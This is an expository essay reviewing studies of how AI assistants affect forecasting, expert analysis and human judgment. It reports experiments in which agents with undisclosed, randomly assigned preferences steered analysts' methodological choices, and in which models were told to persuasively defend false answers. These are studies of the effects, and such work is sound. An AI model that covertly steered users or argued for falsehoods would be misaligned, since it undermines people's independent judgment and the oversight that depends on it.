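Ming emphasizes the last group, which did better than any of the models. But she identified the types afterwards, so people who were already good forecasters may have worked that way. She also writes that this group matched or beat the betting market, although the market's 3.5 is slightly better than the group's 3.8. The average for all 42 people with AI is about 13.6, only a little better than for people without it and far worse than for the models alone. The study has too few groups to settle much.

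AI forecasters have caught up with some of the best human forecasters. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters from the website Metaculus beat a team of the ten best AI systems by 0.26 points per question, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Their lead was 20 points in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a separate test. Good Judgment, in *Not So Fast*, objects that ForecastBench compares new models with human forecasts from 2024. Good Judgment sells human forecasts, so it has an interest in the answer, but the objection is fair. It doesn't apply to the Metaculus results, which include new human forecasts each season.

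No two forecasting experiments have measured the gap between the team and the AI alone in the same way, so it is unclear how the gap has changed over time. It has probably grown for ordinary forecasters. According to earlier work that Schoenegger and colleagues cite, GPT-4 forecast significantly worse than a human crowd in 2023, so people then had less accuracy to lose by overruling it. It is not yet known whether a professional forecaster working with a current model would do better than either alone.

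An AI can be useful here even when it is less accurate than people. *AIA Forecaster* (2025) describes a system that was less accurate than the prices in busy betting markets but still added information to them. The appliance company could look for the same benefit by averaging an analyst's probabilities with the assistant's. To test this without waiting three years, the analyst and the assistant could each give probabilities for fifty smaller events that bear on the Brazil plan, such as a tariff change by June or a price cut by the main competitor before Christmas. Within a year, the company could compare the Brier scores of the analyst, the assistant and the average. The company would still need the panel to judge the memo's argument.

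## Choices on which informed people can differ

Some choices behind the Brazil memo will never have a right answer. The analyst might define success as making a profit within three years or as winning a tenth of the market. Competent colleagues could defend either definition, and her choice may determine what she recommends. According to Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026), people usually assume that experts who hand work to an AI agent still make these decisions themselves. Anthropic, which makes Claude, tested that assumption in a randomized trial.

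### Fifty analysts and a farm programme

In *Who's Aligned to Whom?* (2026), Herdağdelen, Joren and Tamkin asked 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, to evaluate an advisory service for farmers. Each worked with Claude Opus 4.8 in Claude Code, a tool in which Claude writes and runs programs.

The service belonged to a fictional farming cooperative, which subsidized it and let members choose whether to join. The analysts had to estimate its effect and recommend whether to extend the service to every farm or end it. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！* (2026), a Chinese news report, they could also recommend a one-year trial as a compromise. The board wanted productivity to rise by about 3 to 4 percent but had not defined productivity.

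Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the two options for each decision:

| Decision | One option | The other option |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Difference-in-differences | Levels adjustment |
| Farms covered | Enrolled farms | All members |
| Weighting | Every farm equally | By production |
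| Recommendation | Roll out | Discontinue |

An invented example shows how much the first choice can matter. Suppose farms that join grow 6 percent more per hectare but also spend 4 percent more per hectare. The gain in yield per hectare meets the board's threshold, but yield per unit of cost rises by only 1.9 percent (1.06/1.04 − 1), which is below it.

The method matters because the farms that joined may have differed from the others from the start. Suppose their average harvest went from 100 tonnes to 108, while the other farms went from 96 to 101. Difference-in-differences subtracts the second change from the first, which gives an estimated effect of 8 − 5 = 3 tonnes. It assumes both groups' harvests would have grown by the same number of tonnes without the service. A levels adjustment starts from the 7-tonne gap between the later harvests and removes the part that recorded differences,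 such as soil and farm size, can explain. If they explain 2 tonnes, the estimated effect is 5 tonnes. This method assumes the records cover every difference that affects the harvest. The analyst can't fully check either assumption.

An estimate for enrolled farms shows whether the service helped those who wanted it, while an estimate for all members is closer to what the board would get by extending the service. A board that cares about the total harvest would weight farms by production, while one that cares about the typical member would count every farm equally. A real analyst could ask the board about these two choices and about the measure of productivity. Without an answer, she has to guess what the board wants. 新智元 reports that each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points.

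### How a coin flip measures influence

According to Cornelißen (2026), in *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken*, a coin flip decided which option the agent would favour for each analyst and each decision. The analysts did not know this. The agent had hidden instructions to argue honestly, never falsify data, and change its position if the data clearly pointed the other way.

Because a coin flip set each agent's preference, the experimenters could measure deference without knowing which option is better. They could compare how often analysts picked an option when their agent favoured it with how often they picked it when the agent favoured the alternative, and attribute any difference larger than random variation to the agent. If every agent had favoured difference-in-differences and 90 percent of analysts had used it, the experimenters could not have told how many would have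 chosen it anyway.

Herdağdelen and colleagues found that analysts chose the agent's option 86 percent of the time on the four analytical decisions. They would have chosen it 50 percent of the time if the agent had had no influence. The effect of the agent's preference was therefore 86 − 14 = 72 percentage points (p < 0.001).

If nobody picked an option just because the agent opposed it, the agent's preference determined about 72 percent of the decisions. In the other 28 percent, the analyst would have made the same choice whichever option the agent preferred. Half of those choices happened to match the agent's preference, so the total that matched was 72 + 14 = 86 percent.

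When the agent disagreed with analysts who had already taken a position, they switched 60 percent of the time, 53 points more often than when it agreed (p < 0.001). This result probably rests on a few dozen cases at most, because the agent stated its preference before the analyst had taken a position on 77 percent of the decisions. Cornelißen reports that the analysts neither took a position nor asked about alternatives on 39 percent of decisions.

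According to IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026), neither research experience, self-rated expertise, education nor trust in AI reliably changed how far people followed the agent. But the trial had only 50 analysts, so it could have missed all but large differences. The participants had all passed a test of causal inference, but farming was new to them, and nearly a third had worked in analysis for two years or less. An analyst with ten years of experience in farm data might have had firmer views about how to measure a harvest.

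### From the choices to the recommendation

The agent's influence on the final recommendation was less clear. Its preference for rolling out or discontinuing the service shifted recommendations by an estimated 17 percentage points (p = 0.069). The p-value implies a 95 percent confidence interval of roughly −1 to 35 points, so the true effect could be zero or quite large. The agent may also have led some analysts to recommend a policy that their own estimate did not support, but chance could easily explain the estimated 23-point effect (p = 0.11).

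By the time analysts reached the recommendation, they had an estimate and a threshold to compare it with, so the agent had less to argue about. But the agent had already influenced the choices behind the estimate. In an exploratory analysis, Herdağdelen and colleagues predicted whether analysts would recommend rolling out or discontinuing the service, using only the four preferences that the coin flips had assigned for the analytical decisions. The predictions were correct for 82 percent of the recommendations, compared with 61 percent for always guessing the more common one.

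The size of that improvement is uncertain. Four coin flips have 16 possible outcomes, and there were at most 50 recommendations to predict, or about three per outcome. Chance patterns could therefore have made the prediction look more accurate than it would be with new analysts. But the explanation is plausible, because choices that each move an estimate by several points can easily move it across a threshold of 3 or 4 percent.

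### What the analysts remembered

After the task, the analysts recalled most of their decisions accurately, and 52 percent rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. In explaining their choices, 77 percent repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word. Only 15 percent mentioned the agent in any answer. According to Cornelißen, nobody suspected that the agent's preferences had been set in advance, and analysts who always followed those preferences were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else.

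Some of the analysts in the 85 percent may have known where their ideas came from. When asked why she used difference-in-differences, an analyst will normally give a reason for the method, even if she remembers who suggested it. Some of the arguments are also standard, and a trained analyst might have thought of them herself. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether the analysts were persuaded or simply went along.

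The effect is much the same for a director reading the report. The written reasons look like the expert's own judgment, and the director can't tell from them that the expert might have defended the other option just as well. Turner similarly concludes that statements about AI use may miss much of the AI's influence if they depend on people reporting how much they relied on it.

### Did the agent improve the analyses?

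The trial can't show whether analysts judge better or worse with an AI agent than alone, because every analyst in the randomized comparison had the agent. The experimenters randomly assigned only what the agent favoured. They also chose options that were all defensible, so following the agent on them did not make an analysis wrong.

Of the 61 people the researchers recruited, 11 chose not to use the AI agent. IT之家 reports serious flaws in the methods or code of 55 percent of the analyses done without the agent (about 6 of 11), compared with 6 percent of those done with it (about 3 of 50). The median time was 90 minutes without the agent and 65 with it.

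Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference in flaws, but the two groups may have differed before they began. People who turn down a coding agent could be less used to modern tools or less interested in the task. They could also be unusually confident programmers, in which case the comparison would understate the agent's benefit. A randomized comparison is still needed, and these figures are a good reason to run one.

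*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* reports less favourable results for delegation. Among its 20 professionals, those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the data-science exercise but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and checked the agent's output, and they finished less as a result. People chose how much to delegate, so this comparison isn't randomised either. Both findings could be right, because using an agent may prevent many coding errors while delegating nearly everything to it leaves others undetected.

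The timing of the analysis plan also affects how much readers can trust the trial's results. Researchers register a plan so that they can't pick the analysis with the most striking result after seeing the data. Herdağdelen and colleagues registered theirs after the first 17 participants had started. The delay matters little for the 72-point effect, which is so large and simple to calculate that few reasonable changes to the plan could have produced it. It is a greater concern for a borderline result such as the 17-point effect on the recommendation, though the researchers reported that this effect fell short of significance. The 82 percent prediction was not one of the four effects they registered.

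### Is it reasonable to follow the agent?

An analyst who sees two equally good options has little reason to resist advice. She might also follow a colleague who had studied the data, and doing so would save time for parts of the work where mistakes are possible. She could not have known that a coin toss had decided the agent's preference, and could reasonably assume that the agent had found something in the data that favoured one side. According to Cornelißen, the researchers think that many analysts had not yet formed an opinion when the agent gave its view.

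This defence works best if the analyst knows that the choice is close. The agent usually argued for one option and rarely explained why a competent expert might prefer the other. An analyst who hears only the case for yield per hectare may think it is the obvious measure and never tell the board that another measure would reverse the recommendation. Two options can be equally defensible statistically and still have very different consequences for farmers who want to keep the service.

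The directors have more reason to worry than the analyst, because they ask an expert to sign the report partly to get a second judgment. If the agent's preference determined 72 percent of the decisions, the expert would usually have signed the opposite choice had the agent argued for it. The directors therefore learn very little from her agreement about which option suits them better. As Cornelißen points out, reviewing the report for errors would not help, because neither option is an error.

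So following the agent can be sensible for the analyst and still deprive the board of the check it thinks it has. The harm depends on how much the choices affect the result. Four decisions with two options each make 16 possible analyses, and a coding agent can run all of them in little more time than one takes. If 15 of the 16 estimates clear the board's threshold, it hardly matters who made the choices, but if only 8 do, the recommendation depends on those choices, and the board should hear about it before it votes. Turner likewise wants to be able to explain how the alternatives might change his conclusions before he puts his name to an analysis.

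### When everyone asks the same assistant

The coin flips varied the agents' preferences from one analyst to another. Ordinary users of the same model don't get that variety. Without assigned preferences, the agent chose the same five options in 91 percent of runs. It would have chosen any particular set of five in about 3 percent of runs (1 in 32) if it had picked at random.

Suppose two analysts work separately with agents that favour the same options, and each follows her agent 86 percent of the time. They make the same choice on 0.86² + 0.14² = 76 percent of decisions. Two analysts who chose independently and favoured neither option on average would agree on 50 percent. The correlation between the assisted analysts' choices is 0.72² = 0.52.

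If a board consults n analysts whose choices have a correlation of ρ, their combined opinion is equivalent to about n/(1 + (n − 1)ρ) independent opinions. For ten analysts with a correlation of 0.52, that is 10/(1 + 9 × 0.52) ≈ 1.8. If nine of the ten chose the same option, support would look overwhelming, but the board would have learned only about as much as it could from two people working without the agent.

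This is only a rough guide to ordinary use. The agents in the trial had instructions to favour one side, and an agent without them may argue less firmly. Analysts also have similar training, so they would often agree even without AI. Still, the calculation shows why the researchers, according to IT之家, warn that many teams using one model could reach a false consensus. They are particularly concerned about AI safety reviews, where an AI company might count several analysts who used the same model as independent reviewers.

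A model's default choices may reflect its prior assumptions about a subject. *Bayesian and Motivated Reasoning in AI Agents* (2026) tested this by giving AI agents the same medical evidence under different descriptions. In one experiment, the evidence pointed to a harmful effect. The agents always concluded that there was harm when told the data concerned alcohol, which is widely considered harmful. They did so 88 percentage points less often when the description made harm surprising.

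Clearer instructions reduced the gap to 72 points when the prompt asked for the total causal effect, and to 54 when it also explained that follow-up visits and medication use came after the exposure. That explanation matters because adjusting for something the exposure causes can hide part of the harm. The farm cooperative's board could have narrowed the agent's choices in a similar way by defining productivity. But 54 points is still a large gap, so even careful instructions may leave every user of a model with the same slant.

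### Better stories that are more alike

An early experiment with short fiction found that AI could improve individual work while reducing variety. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity of novel content* (Doshi and Hauser, 2024), about 300 people wrote eight-sentence stories. Some worked alone, some could get one story idea from GPT-4, and some could get up to five. Another 600 people rated the stories on novelty and on usefulness, which included whether a story could be developed into a book.

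Writers who could see up to five of the model's ideas scored about 8 percent higher on novelty and 9 percent higher on usefulness than those who worked alone. Writers who scored lowest on a separate word test of creativity gained the most. Doshi and Hauser also compared the stories with one another, using software that represents the meaning of a text as a list of numbers, and found that stories written with the model's ideas were more alike. They compare this to a social dilemma, because each writer has a good reason to use the AI, but readers end up with a narrower range of stories.

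As with the human-AI teams' advertisements, someone who reads one story at a time can easily miss how similar the stories are. A story about a sailor finding a talking map may seem highly original to a reader who hasn't seen twenty others with the same map.

Argumentative essays are closer to analysis than fiction is. In *Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?*, Padmakumar and He (2023) had people write essays alone, with a basic language model, or with InstructGPT, a version trained on human feedback (*Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?*, 2026, describes the design). Only InstructGPT made the essays significantly more alike, mainly because the text it contributed was more uniform. The sentences people wrote themselves stayed about as varied as before. This suggests that essays can become more alike even when their writers' thinking does not, though the models are now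 very old.

Much of the later evidence concerns AI working alone. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (2026), a paper on legal judgments, cites a 2025 study by Jiang and colleagues in which models repeated themselves on open-ended questions and different models gave very similar answers. It also cites a 2026 study by Wenger and Kenett, which found that models' answers to standard creativity tests were much more alike than people's, even after accounting for how the answers were structured. If different models tend to produce the same ideas, a company can't restore variety just by buying assistants from several developers.

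But models that give similar answers don't necessarily make their users more alike. *Does AI Homogenize Student Thinking?* points out that most earlier studies compared purely human text with purely AI text, so they did not show what happens when people use AI to improve their own writing. For analytical work, the Anthropic trial is the most direct evidence that a model's preferences carry over into what experts produce, although it measured how much analysts followed their agents, not how similar their reports became.

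How people use an assistant may also matter. *Linguistic Monoculture in LLM-Assisted Language Use* (2026) presents a mathematical model of writers who gradually adapt to an AI's style. The writers may all settle on one style or keep distinct ones, depending on whether they share an assistant or have personalized ones, and on whether the assistant learns from their writing. The model concerns language, but personalization could plausibly preserve differences in analysis too. It might, however, reinforce each analyst's habits. Giving people several assistants with different roles is another possible way to preserve differences, and *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) tests it with writers.

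### When variety matters more than the average

If an appliance company asks ten analysts to each propose a new market and will pursue only the best proposal, variety among the proposals can matter more than a higher average quality.

Suppose proposals written without the assistant score 5.0 on average, with a standard deviation of 2, and have nothing in common. The highest of ten normally distributed scores is typically 1.54 standard deviations above the average, so the company can expect its best proposal to score 5.0 + 1.54 × 2 = 8.1. With the assistant, the average rises to 6.0, but several analysts now propose the same country, so their proposals tend to succeed or fail together. If the scores have a correlation of ρ, the expected best score is

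6.0 + 1.54 × 2 × √(1 − ρ).

At a correlation of 0.7, the best proposal scores 7.7 on average, so the proposal the company will use is worse than it would be without the assistant, even though the typical proposal is a full point better. The assistant is worth having if the correlation is below about 0.54. With only three analysts, it is worth having up to about 0.83, because there is less to gain from choosing among them. This assumes that the company can recognize the best proposal. If it chooses badly, a higher average matters more.

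Variety also helps when the company averages several estimates, because independent errors partly cancel out. Suppose ten analysts estimate the size of the Brazilian market with a typical error of 20 percent each. If their errors are unrelated, the average of the ten has a typical error of 20/√10 = 6.3 percent. Suppose an assistant then cuts each analyst's error to 15 percent but gives the errors a correlation of 0.5. The typical error of the average rises to 15 × √(0.5 + 0.5/10) = 11.1 percent, so the company's combined estimate is less accurate even though each analyst has improved.

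In research, differences between analysts can show how uncertain an answer is. If all the teams that studied immigration and support for social policy had used the same AI agent and accepted its defaults, their estimates might have agreed more closely even though the evidence was no stronger.

Some of the variety is noise, though, and not worth keeping. The company can estimate how much of it is noise by giving some analysts the same case twice, a few months apart and without the assistant. If they disagree with their own earlier choices about as often as with their colleagues' choices, most of the variety is noise. If they repeat their own choices but differ from one another, they probably hold different assumptions or priorities.

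## How people combine the assistant's answer with their own

An analyst and her AI assistant each estimate how many refrigerators Brazilians will buy next year. How far she should move her estimate toward the assistant's depends on how accurate each of them usually is and how often they err in the same direction. If she gives the assistant's estimate the wrong weight, her final answer can be less accurate than her original one.

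### Accuracy, overlap and weight

Suppose neither estimate tends to be too high or too low. The analyst is typically off by 1 million refrigerators and the assistant by 2 million, so their error variances (average squared errors) are 1 and 4. If she gives the assistant's figure a weight of w and her own a weight of 1 − w, the error variance of the combined estimate is

(1 − w)² × 1 + w² × 4 + 2w(1 − w) × c,

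where c is the covariance of the two errors, meaning their correlation times 1 times 2.

If the errors are independent, c is 0 and the best weight on the assistant is 0.2. The variance is then 0.64 + 0.16 = 0.8, so a much less accurate source still improves her estimate. If the errors have a correlation of 0.5, c is 1 and the variance simplifies to 1 + 3w². The best weight is now zero because the assistant's errors no longer cancel enough of hers, even though it is as accurate as before. If the analyst still gives the assistant a weight of 0.2, her variance rises to 1.12, which is worse than working alone.

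In general, the best weight on the assistant is (H − c)/(H + A − 2c), where H and A are the person's and the AI's error variances and c is the covariance of their errors. The review *Forecast combinations* (2022) traces this method to a 1969 paper by Bates and Granger, and *Corrected Forecast Combinations* (2026) gives the version for any number of forecasts. With the best weight, the combination is never worse than the better source. The less accurate source should get a positive weight only if the correlation between the two errors is below the ratio of the smaller typical error to the larger one. That ratio is 1/2 in this example.

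Now suppose the assistant is the better forecaster, with a variance of 1 against the analyst's 4, and their errors are independent. She should give its forecast a weight of 0.8. But earlier research cited by Marcoccia and colleagues found that people typically move only about a third of the way toward an adviser's answer. At that weight, her variance falls from 4 to 1.9, which is a large improvement but still well above the assistant's. The pooled experiments found the same pattern when the AI was stronger.

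People's errors and models' errors overlap. *Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (2026) found positive correlations between them in two sets of forecasting data, strong in one and more modest in the other. The researchers then changed the prompts to try to make the models' errors run opposite to people's. This worked in only one of 12 combinations of prompt and task, with a prompt that asked for contrarian reasoning. In the first example, the analyst needs only a correlation below 0.5, not opposite errors. But she has no record of how often she and the assistant have been wrong together, so she has to guess how much weight to give its answer.

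### Counting the same evidence twice

*AI-Assisted Classification under Correlation Neglect and Trust* (Kong, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) models how people might give the assistant's answer the wrong weight. The model builds on ideas from *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026), which treats the effect of AI help as the value of the new information it provides minus a penalty for misusing it.

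The model concerns questions with two possible answers, each equally likely at first. The person and the AI each have some clues, which usually point to the right answer but sometimes mislead. The overlap is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. She learns the full strength of the AI's evidence and adds it to her own. How well she combines them depends on how far she allows for the overlap and on her trust, a number by which she multiplies the AI's evidence. A trust of 1 leaves that evidence unchanged, and a trust of 0.5 halves it.

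Someone who allows fully for the overlap and has a trust of 1 never does worse on average than she or the AI would alone. Worse judgments come from correlation neglect, which means treating everything the AI provides as new.

Suppose a person has 70 clues, enough to be right 76.0 percent of the time. An AI has 20 clues, of which she already has 18. If she added only the two new ones, she would be right 76.3 percent of the time. Instead she counts 18 of her own clues twice, so when those happen to mislead, they mislead her with double force. Her accuracy falls to 75.1 percent. The formulas in the paper give these results for a trust of 1 and an overlap of 90 percent:

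| Clues the AI has | Clues shared with the person | AI alone | Person alone | Person with AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 60.5% | 76.0% | 75.3% |
| 20 | 18 | 64.7% | 76.0% | 75.1% |
| 60 | 54 | 74.4% | 76.0% | 76.2% |

The person does worse with the 20-clue AI than with the less capable 10-clue AI, because the 20-clue AI gives her more evidence to count twice and hardly any that is new. Once the AI has more than 56 clues, the benefit of the new clues outweighs the harm from double counting, and she does better with it than alone. Above about 75 clues, the AI alone does better than the two together. Kong and colleagues call these three regions impairment, complementarity and automation.

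In the model, an AI can harm someone who neglects correlation only if the overlap exceeds 1 − trust/2, which is half the AI's clues at a trust of 1 and three quarters at a trust of 0.5. Some distrust therefore protects people from an AI that mostly repeats what they know, but it is a disadvantage when the AI is strong. At an overlap of 50 percent and a trust of 1, the AI alone overtakes the team when it has 1.62 times the person's evidence. At a trust of 0.5, it needs only 1.41 times.

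The harm from double counting is small in this model. At a trust of 1, the person's accuracy never falls more than about 1.4 percentage points below what it would be unaided, and larger losses occur only if she also trusts the AI too much. Someone who neglects the overlap can do worse than she would alone or worse than the AI would alone, but never both at once. WebWire's press release on the research, *A new model helps AI and humans team up effectively*, therefore overstates the harm when it says that high overlap and high neglect make the team worse than either would be alone.

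### Estimates from real answers

Kong and colleagues tested their framework on ChatBench, a data set published in 2025. Online workers answered multiple-choice questions on mathematics, physics and moral reasoning and said how confident they were. They then saw an answer from GPT-4o or Llama-3.1-8B, two models from 2024, and could change their own. The analysis covers 2,199 answers from 315 workers.

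| | Workers with AI | AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 85.1% | 88.4% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 79.5% | 78.7% |

Workers were right 61.2 percent of the time alone and did much better with either model. GPT-4o alone was more accurate than the workers who used it (p = 0.002), while Llama alone was about as accurate as its users. The analysis left out cases in which the model did not commit to an answer, which probably overstates how accurate the models alone would be in ordinary use.

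Kong and colleagues estimate the workers' trust at 0.285, little more than a quarter of the ideal weight. At that level of trust, a worker treats an answer with a 95 percent chance of being right (odds of 19 to 1) as if it had only a 70 percent chance (odds of about 2.3 to 1). The benchmark is demanding, because the researchers calculated the strength of the AI's evidence by having each model answer the same question up to 50 times and counting how often it was right. The workers saw only one answer, so part of their apparent distrust may come from not knowing when the model was reliable.

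The researchers also simulated a rule that chose between the worker's answer and the model's using the worker's confidence and the model's record on the question. When the two answers disagreed, the rule chose GPT-4o's 92 percent of the time, compared with 70 percent for real workers, and raised accuracy by 2.6 points. With Llama, the rule was 1.4 points less accurate than the workers. The workers could read Llama's reasoning and sometimes see that it was bad, while the rule did not take the reasoning into account.

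The data provide little evidence about the model's most striking prediction, that double counting can cause harm. At a trust of 0.285, harm begins only when overlap exceeds 86 percent, and estimated overlap was 7 percent for GPT-4o and 13 percent for Llama. The analysis also rejects the hypothesis that workers ignored the overlap completely, but it can't determine how much of it they allowed for. ChatBench therefore supports the claim that people underweight a strong AI, but leaves open whether double counting ever does serious damage in practice.

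### The disappearance of "I don't know"

The workers in ChatBench had to pick an answer, but an analyst can also write that the evidence doesn't support a conclusion. People with an AI almost never made that kind of admission in experiments that Marcoccia and colleagues published in July 2026.

The six questions were about visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform in *Bend It Like Beckham*. The assistant was Step 3.5 Flash, which got nearly all of them wrong. In the first experiment, people could ask the live model each question. In the next three, they could request one of its recorded answers, and in the last, they were shown an answer automatically. In the last three experiments, some people gained 10 cents for a right answer, lost 10 cents for a wrong one and got nothing for declining to answer.

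Across the five experiments, people without the assistant declined to answer 17 to 44 percent of the time. People with it declined 1 to 8 percent of the time. The fourth experiment, with 843 people, shows where the missing "I don't know" answers went:

| | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no money at stake | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| AI, no money at stake | 11% | 87% | 2% |
| No AI, money at stake | 27% | 32% | 41% |
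| AI, money at stake | 16% | 76% | 8% |

If the assistant had only filled gaps in what people knew, the share of right answers would have stayed at about 28 percent. It fell to 11 percent, so people also gave up answers they would have got right. In the experiments without money at stake, combined, people were right 27.5 percent of the time without the assistant and 9.2 percent with it. Only one experiment measured confidence, on a scale from 0 to 100. The assistant raised it from 38 to 74 when people could lose money, and from 30 to 76 when they couldn't.

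With money at stake, people asked for the assistant's answer on 4.5 of the six questions instead of 5.3, and got more right. But under the payment rule, those with the assistant would still have lost 36 cents on average, compared with 3 cents for those without it. Money increased "I don't know" answers by about the same amount in both groups, although the researchers had predicted that the assistant would make people less responsive to the threat of losing money by guessing.

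Relying on the advice could have been sensible delegation, because the participants didn't know it was nearly always wrong. Marcoccia and colleagues argue that the errors rule this out, but someone used to a good chatbot has reason to expect it to know what colour a famous film's uniforms are. GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash often did get the questions right, apart from the hardest one. The result on confidence is more worrying, because people with the assistant had no way of knowing that this was an occasion to check.

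### Assistants that are wrong every time

People might learn to distrust a bad assistant if they use it for longer. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, tested this in four experiments with GPT-4.5 and GPT-5, both from 2025. In the first three, students answered 30 two-option questions on science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with GPT-4.5. The researchers told the model which answer to argue for, whether right or wrong. In the first four discussions, the model was always right, always wrong or, in two of the experiments, right half the time. In the fifth, it disagreed with the student.

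The table shows how often it persuaded the student on that fifth question. "Feedback" means students had learned the right answer after each discussion.

| Student's confidence on the fifth question | Assistant's record | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low (about 22%) | Always right | 95% | 90% |
| Low (about 22%) | Always wrong | 61% | 89% |
| High (95%) | Always right | 67% | 38% |
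| High (95%) | Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row persuaded about as many people as one that had been right four times (the gap between 38 and 48 percent could easily be chance). With feedback, people adjusted to the assistant's record. The low-confidence figures overstate the assistant's influence, because the researchers estimate that about 40 percent of those students would have switched by chance. The high-confidence figures are stronger evidence of its influence, because those students were right and nearly certain of it. Without feedback, the assistant with the bad record still persuaded almost half of them to change their answers.

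Trust started high and fell when people saw mistakes. In the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded people in 83 percent of their first disagreements, before it had any track record, while human advisers persuaded them in 50 percent. Prior knowledge also protected people somewhat. In an analysis of all four experiments, people with the right answer gave it up 82 percent of the time when they were 50 percent confident in it and 60 percent of the time when they were 90 percent confident.

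Berger and colleagues found hints in older experiments that feedback improves human-AI teams, and they called for experiments that vary feedback directly. Jones and colleagues did this in their third experiment, but they measured trust rather than whether teams did better than both the person alone and the AI alone. The conditions were also harder than in ordinary use. The assistant had been told to defend a false answer as persuasively as possible, while ordinary assistants make mistakes but have no such instruction. The students could not look up the physics, as a real user could, and they faced trick questions on which they scored no better than a coin toss.

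### Does a better assistant make people careless?

People may also use an assistant badly because they stop doing the work themselves. The best-known evidence is an experiment in Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, a 2022 working paper that *The Cybernetic Teammate* still cites as unpublished. The experiment used a prediction algorithm, not a language model.

Dell'Acqua argues that a better AI can lead to worse decisions because people make less effort when they use it. Suppose a recruiter always judges an application correctly when she studies it carefully, but she finds the effort worthwhile only if the AI has more than a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the AI is right 75 percent of the time, she studies every application and makes no mistakes. If it is right 85 percent of the time, she accepts its verdict and is wrong on 15 percent of applications.

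To test this, he hired 181 professional recruiters to judge 44 applications each, only on mathematical ability. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's mathematics, so he knew the right answers. Recruiters worked without AI or with an algorithm that was right 75, 85 or 100 percent of the time. They knew which one they had, and practised with feedback before the 32 applications that counted.

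| | No AI | 75% AI | 85% AI | Perfect AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right decisions | 72.3% | 75.4% | 74.4% | 84.8% |
| Seconds per application | 20 | 30 | 19 | 19 |
| Followed the AI | – | 53% | 74% | 85% |

The paper reports that recruiters did better with the worse algorithm, but the difference in right decisions is one percentage point and could easily be chance (p = 0.52). The advantage is close to significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06) only on a second measure, which also gives credit for confidence in right answers.

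Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, sees the opposite lesson as the obvious one. Recruiters using the 85 percent algorithm were right only 74 percent of the time, so the algorithm would have done better alone. He would take people out of such simple prediction tasks. He also points out that the recruiters read that one algorithm had performed "very well" and made "a few" mistakes, while the other had performed "well" and made "some", so the wording might have caused the difference. He doubts that the accuracy result would replicate but is more optimistic about the results for time and effort.

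Even those results don't quite show people becoming inattentive. Recruiters with the 85 percent algorithm spent about as long on each application as recruiters with no AI. Those with the 75 percent algorithm spent ten seconds longer, perhaps because they had to decide whether to believe it. The figures for how often recruiters followed the AI are also puzzling. If they agreed with the 75 percent algorithm on only 53 percent of applications and were right on 75.4 percent, they must have corrected about 95 percent of its mistakes. That is hard to believe, since recruiters were right only 72 percent of the time without help, so "following" may have meant something narrower than agreeing.

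*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* provides better evidence of reduced effort. In experiments with 1,222 people on arithmetic and reading comprehension, those who had used an AI for 10 to 15 minutes gave up more often once they lost it than people who had never had it. But the experiments measured effort after the help ended, so they don't show whether people check less while they still have it.

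### Where no answer is right

All these experiments used questions with an answer key. Some of the findings probably apply to the Brazil memo, but researchers have tested very few of them on that kind of task.

People seem likely to double count evidence with an assistant too. If the analyst gives the assistant the folder she has just read and it reaches her conclusion, the agreement can feel like a second opinion, even though she already had most of its evidence. Nobody can say how much weight the memo's argument as a whole deserved. A researcher interviewed by MIT IDE, which studies the digital economy, says more generally that there is no natural standard for how people should combine generative AI's output with what they know. Error variance has no meaning for a choice between values.

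The finding on feedback may be the most relevant to the analyst. She seldom finds out promptly whether the assistant was right, so she is in much the same position as the students without feedback, who could not tell a good assistant from a bad one by its record. No one has tested whether she would also stop writing "the evidence doesn't settle this." An easy test would be to give analysts a folder that supports no recommendation and count how many make one anyway.

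Confidence seems to work similarly on open-ended tasks. In *Metacognition and Confidence Dynamics in Advice Taking from Generative AI* (2025), 200 people planned four events each and asked an AI for advice on 81 percent of them. People who were less confident in themselves and more confident in the AI asked more often and submitted plans closer to its advice. The plans had no right or wrong answers, so the study doesn't show whether people should have relied on the AI as much as they did.

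Evidence on moral choices is mixed. *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025) found that people followed a chatbot's advice on a moral dilemma whether or not it gave reasons. The paper also notes that research on advice in matters of judgment or taste is rare. But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026), people made similar decisions about donating money whether they had talked to a language model, another person or nobody. They may have had firmer views about their own money than Anthropic's analysts had about how to measure a harvest. The model was also more sycophantic than the human advisers, and an assistant that mostly agrees with each person can make everyone surer of their choice without changing the average donation.

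## How results differ between users and change with use

When two analysts gain an average of one point from an assistant, one may have gained three points and the other lost one. In many experiments the weaker workers gained most from an assistant, but in a few they gained least or were harmed. The result may depend on what the assistant gives them.

Suppose the assistant can write a memo that the panel would score at 6.5. An analyst who usually scores 4 gains 2.5 points by handing it in, while one who usually scores 7 loses half a point. Suppose instead that the assistant offers ten suggestions. Five would each raise a memo's score by half a point, and the other five would each lower it by half a point. Each analyst uses five of the ten. The stronger analyst picks four good ones and one bad one and gains 1.5 points. The weaker analyst picks two good ones and three bad ones and loses half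 a point.

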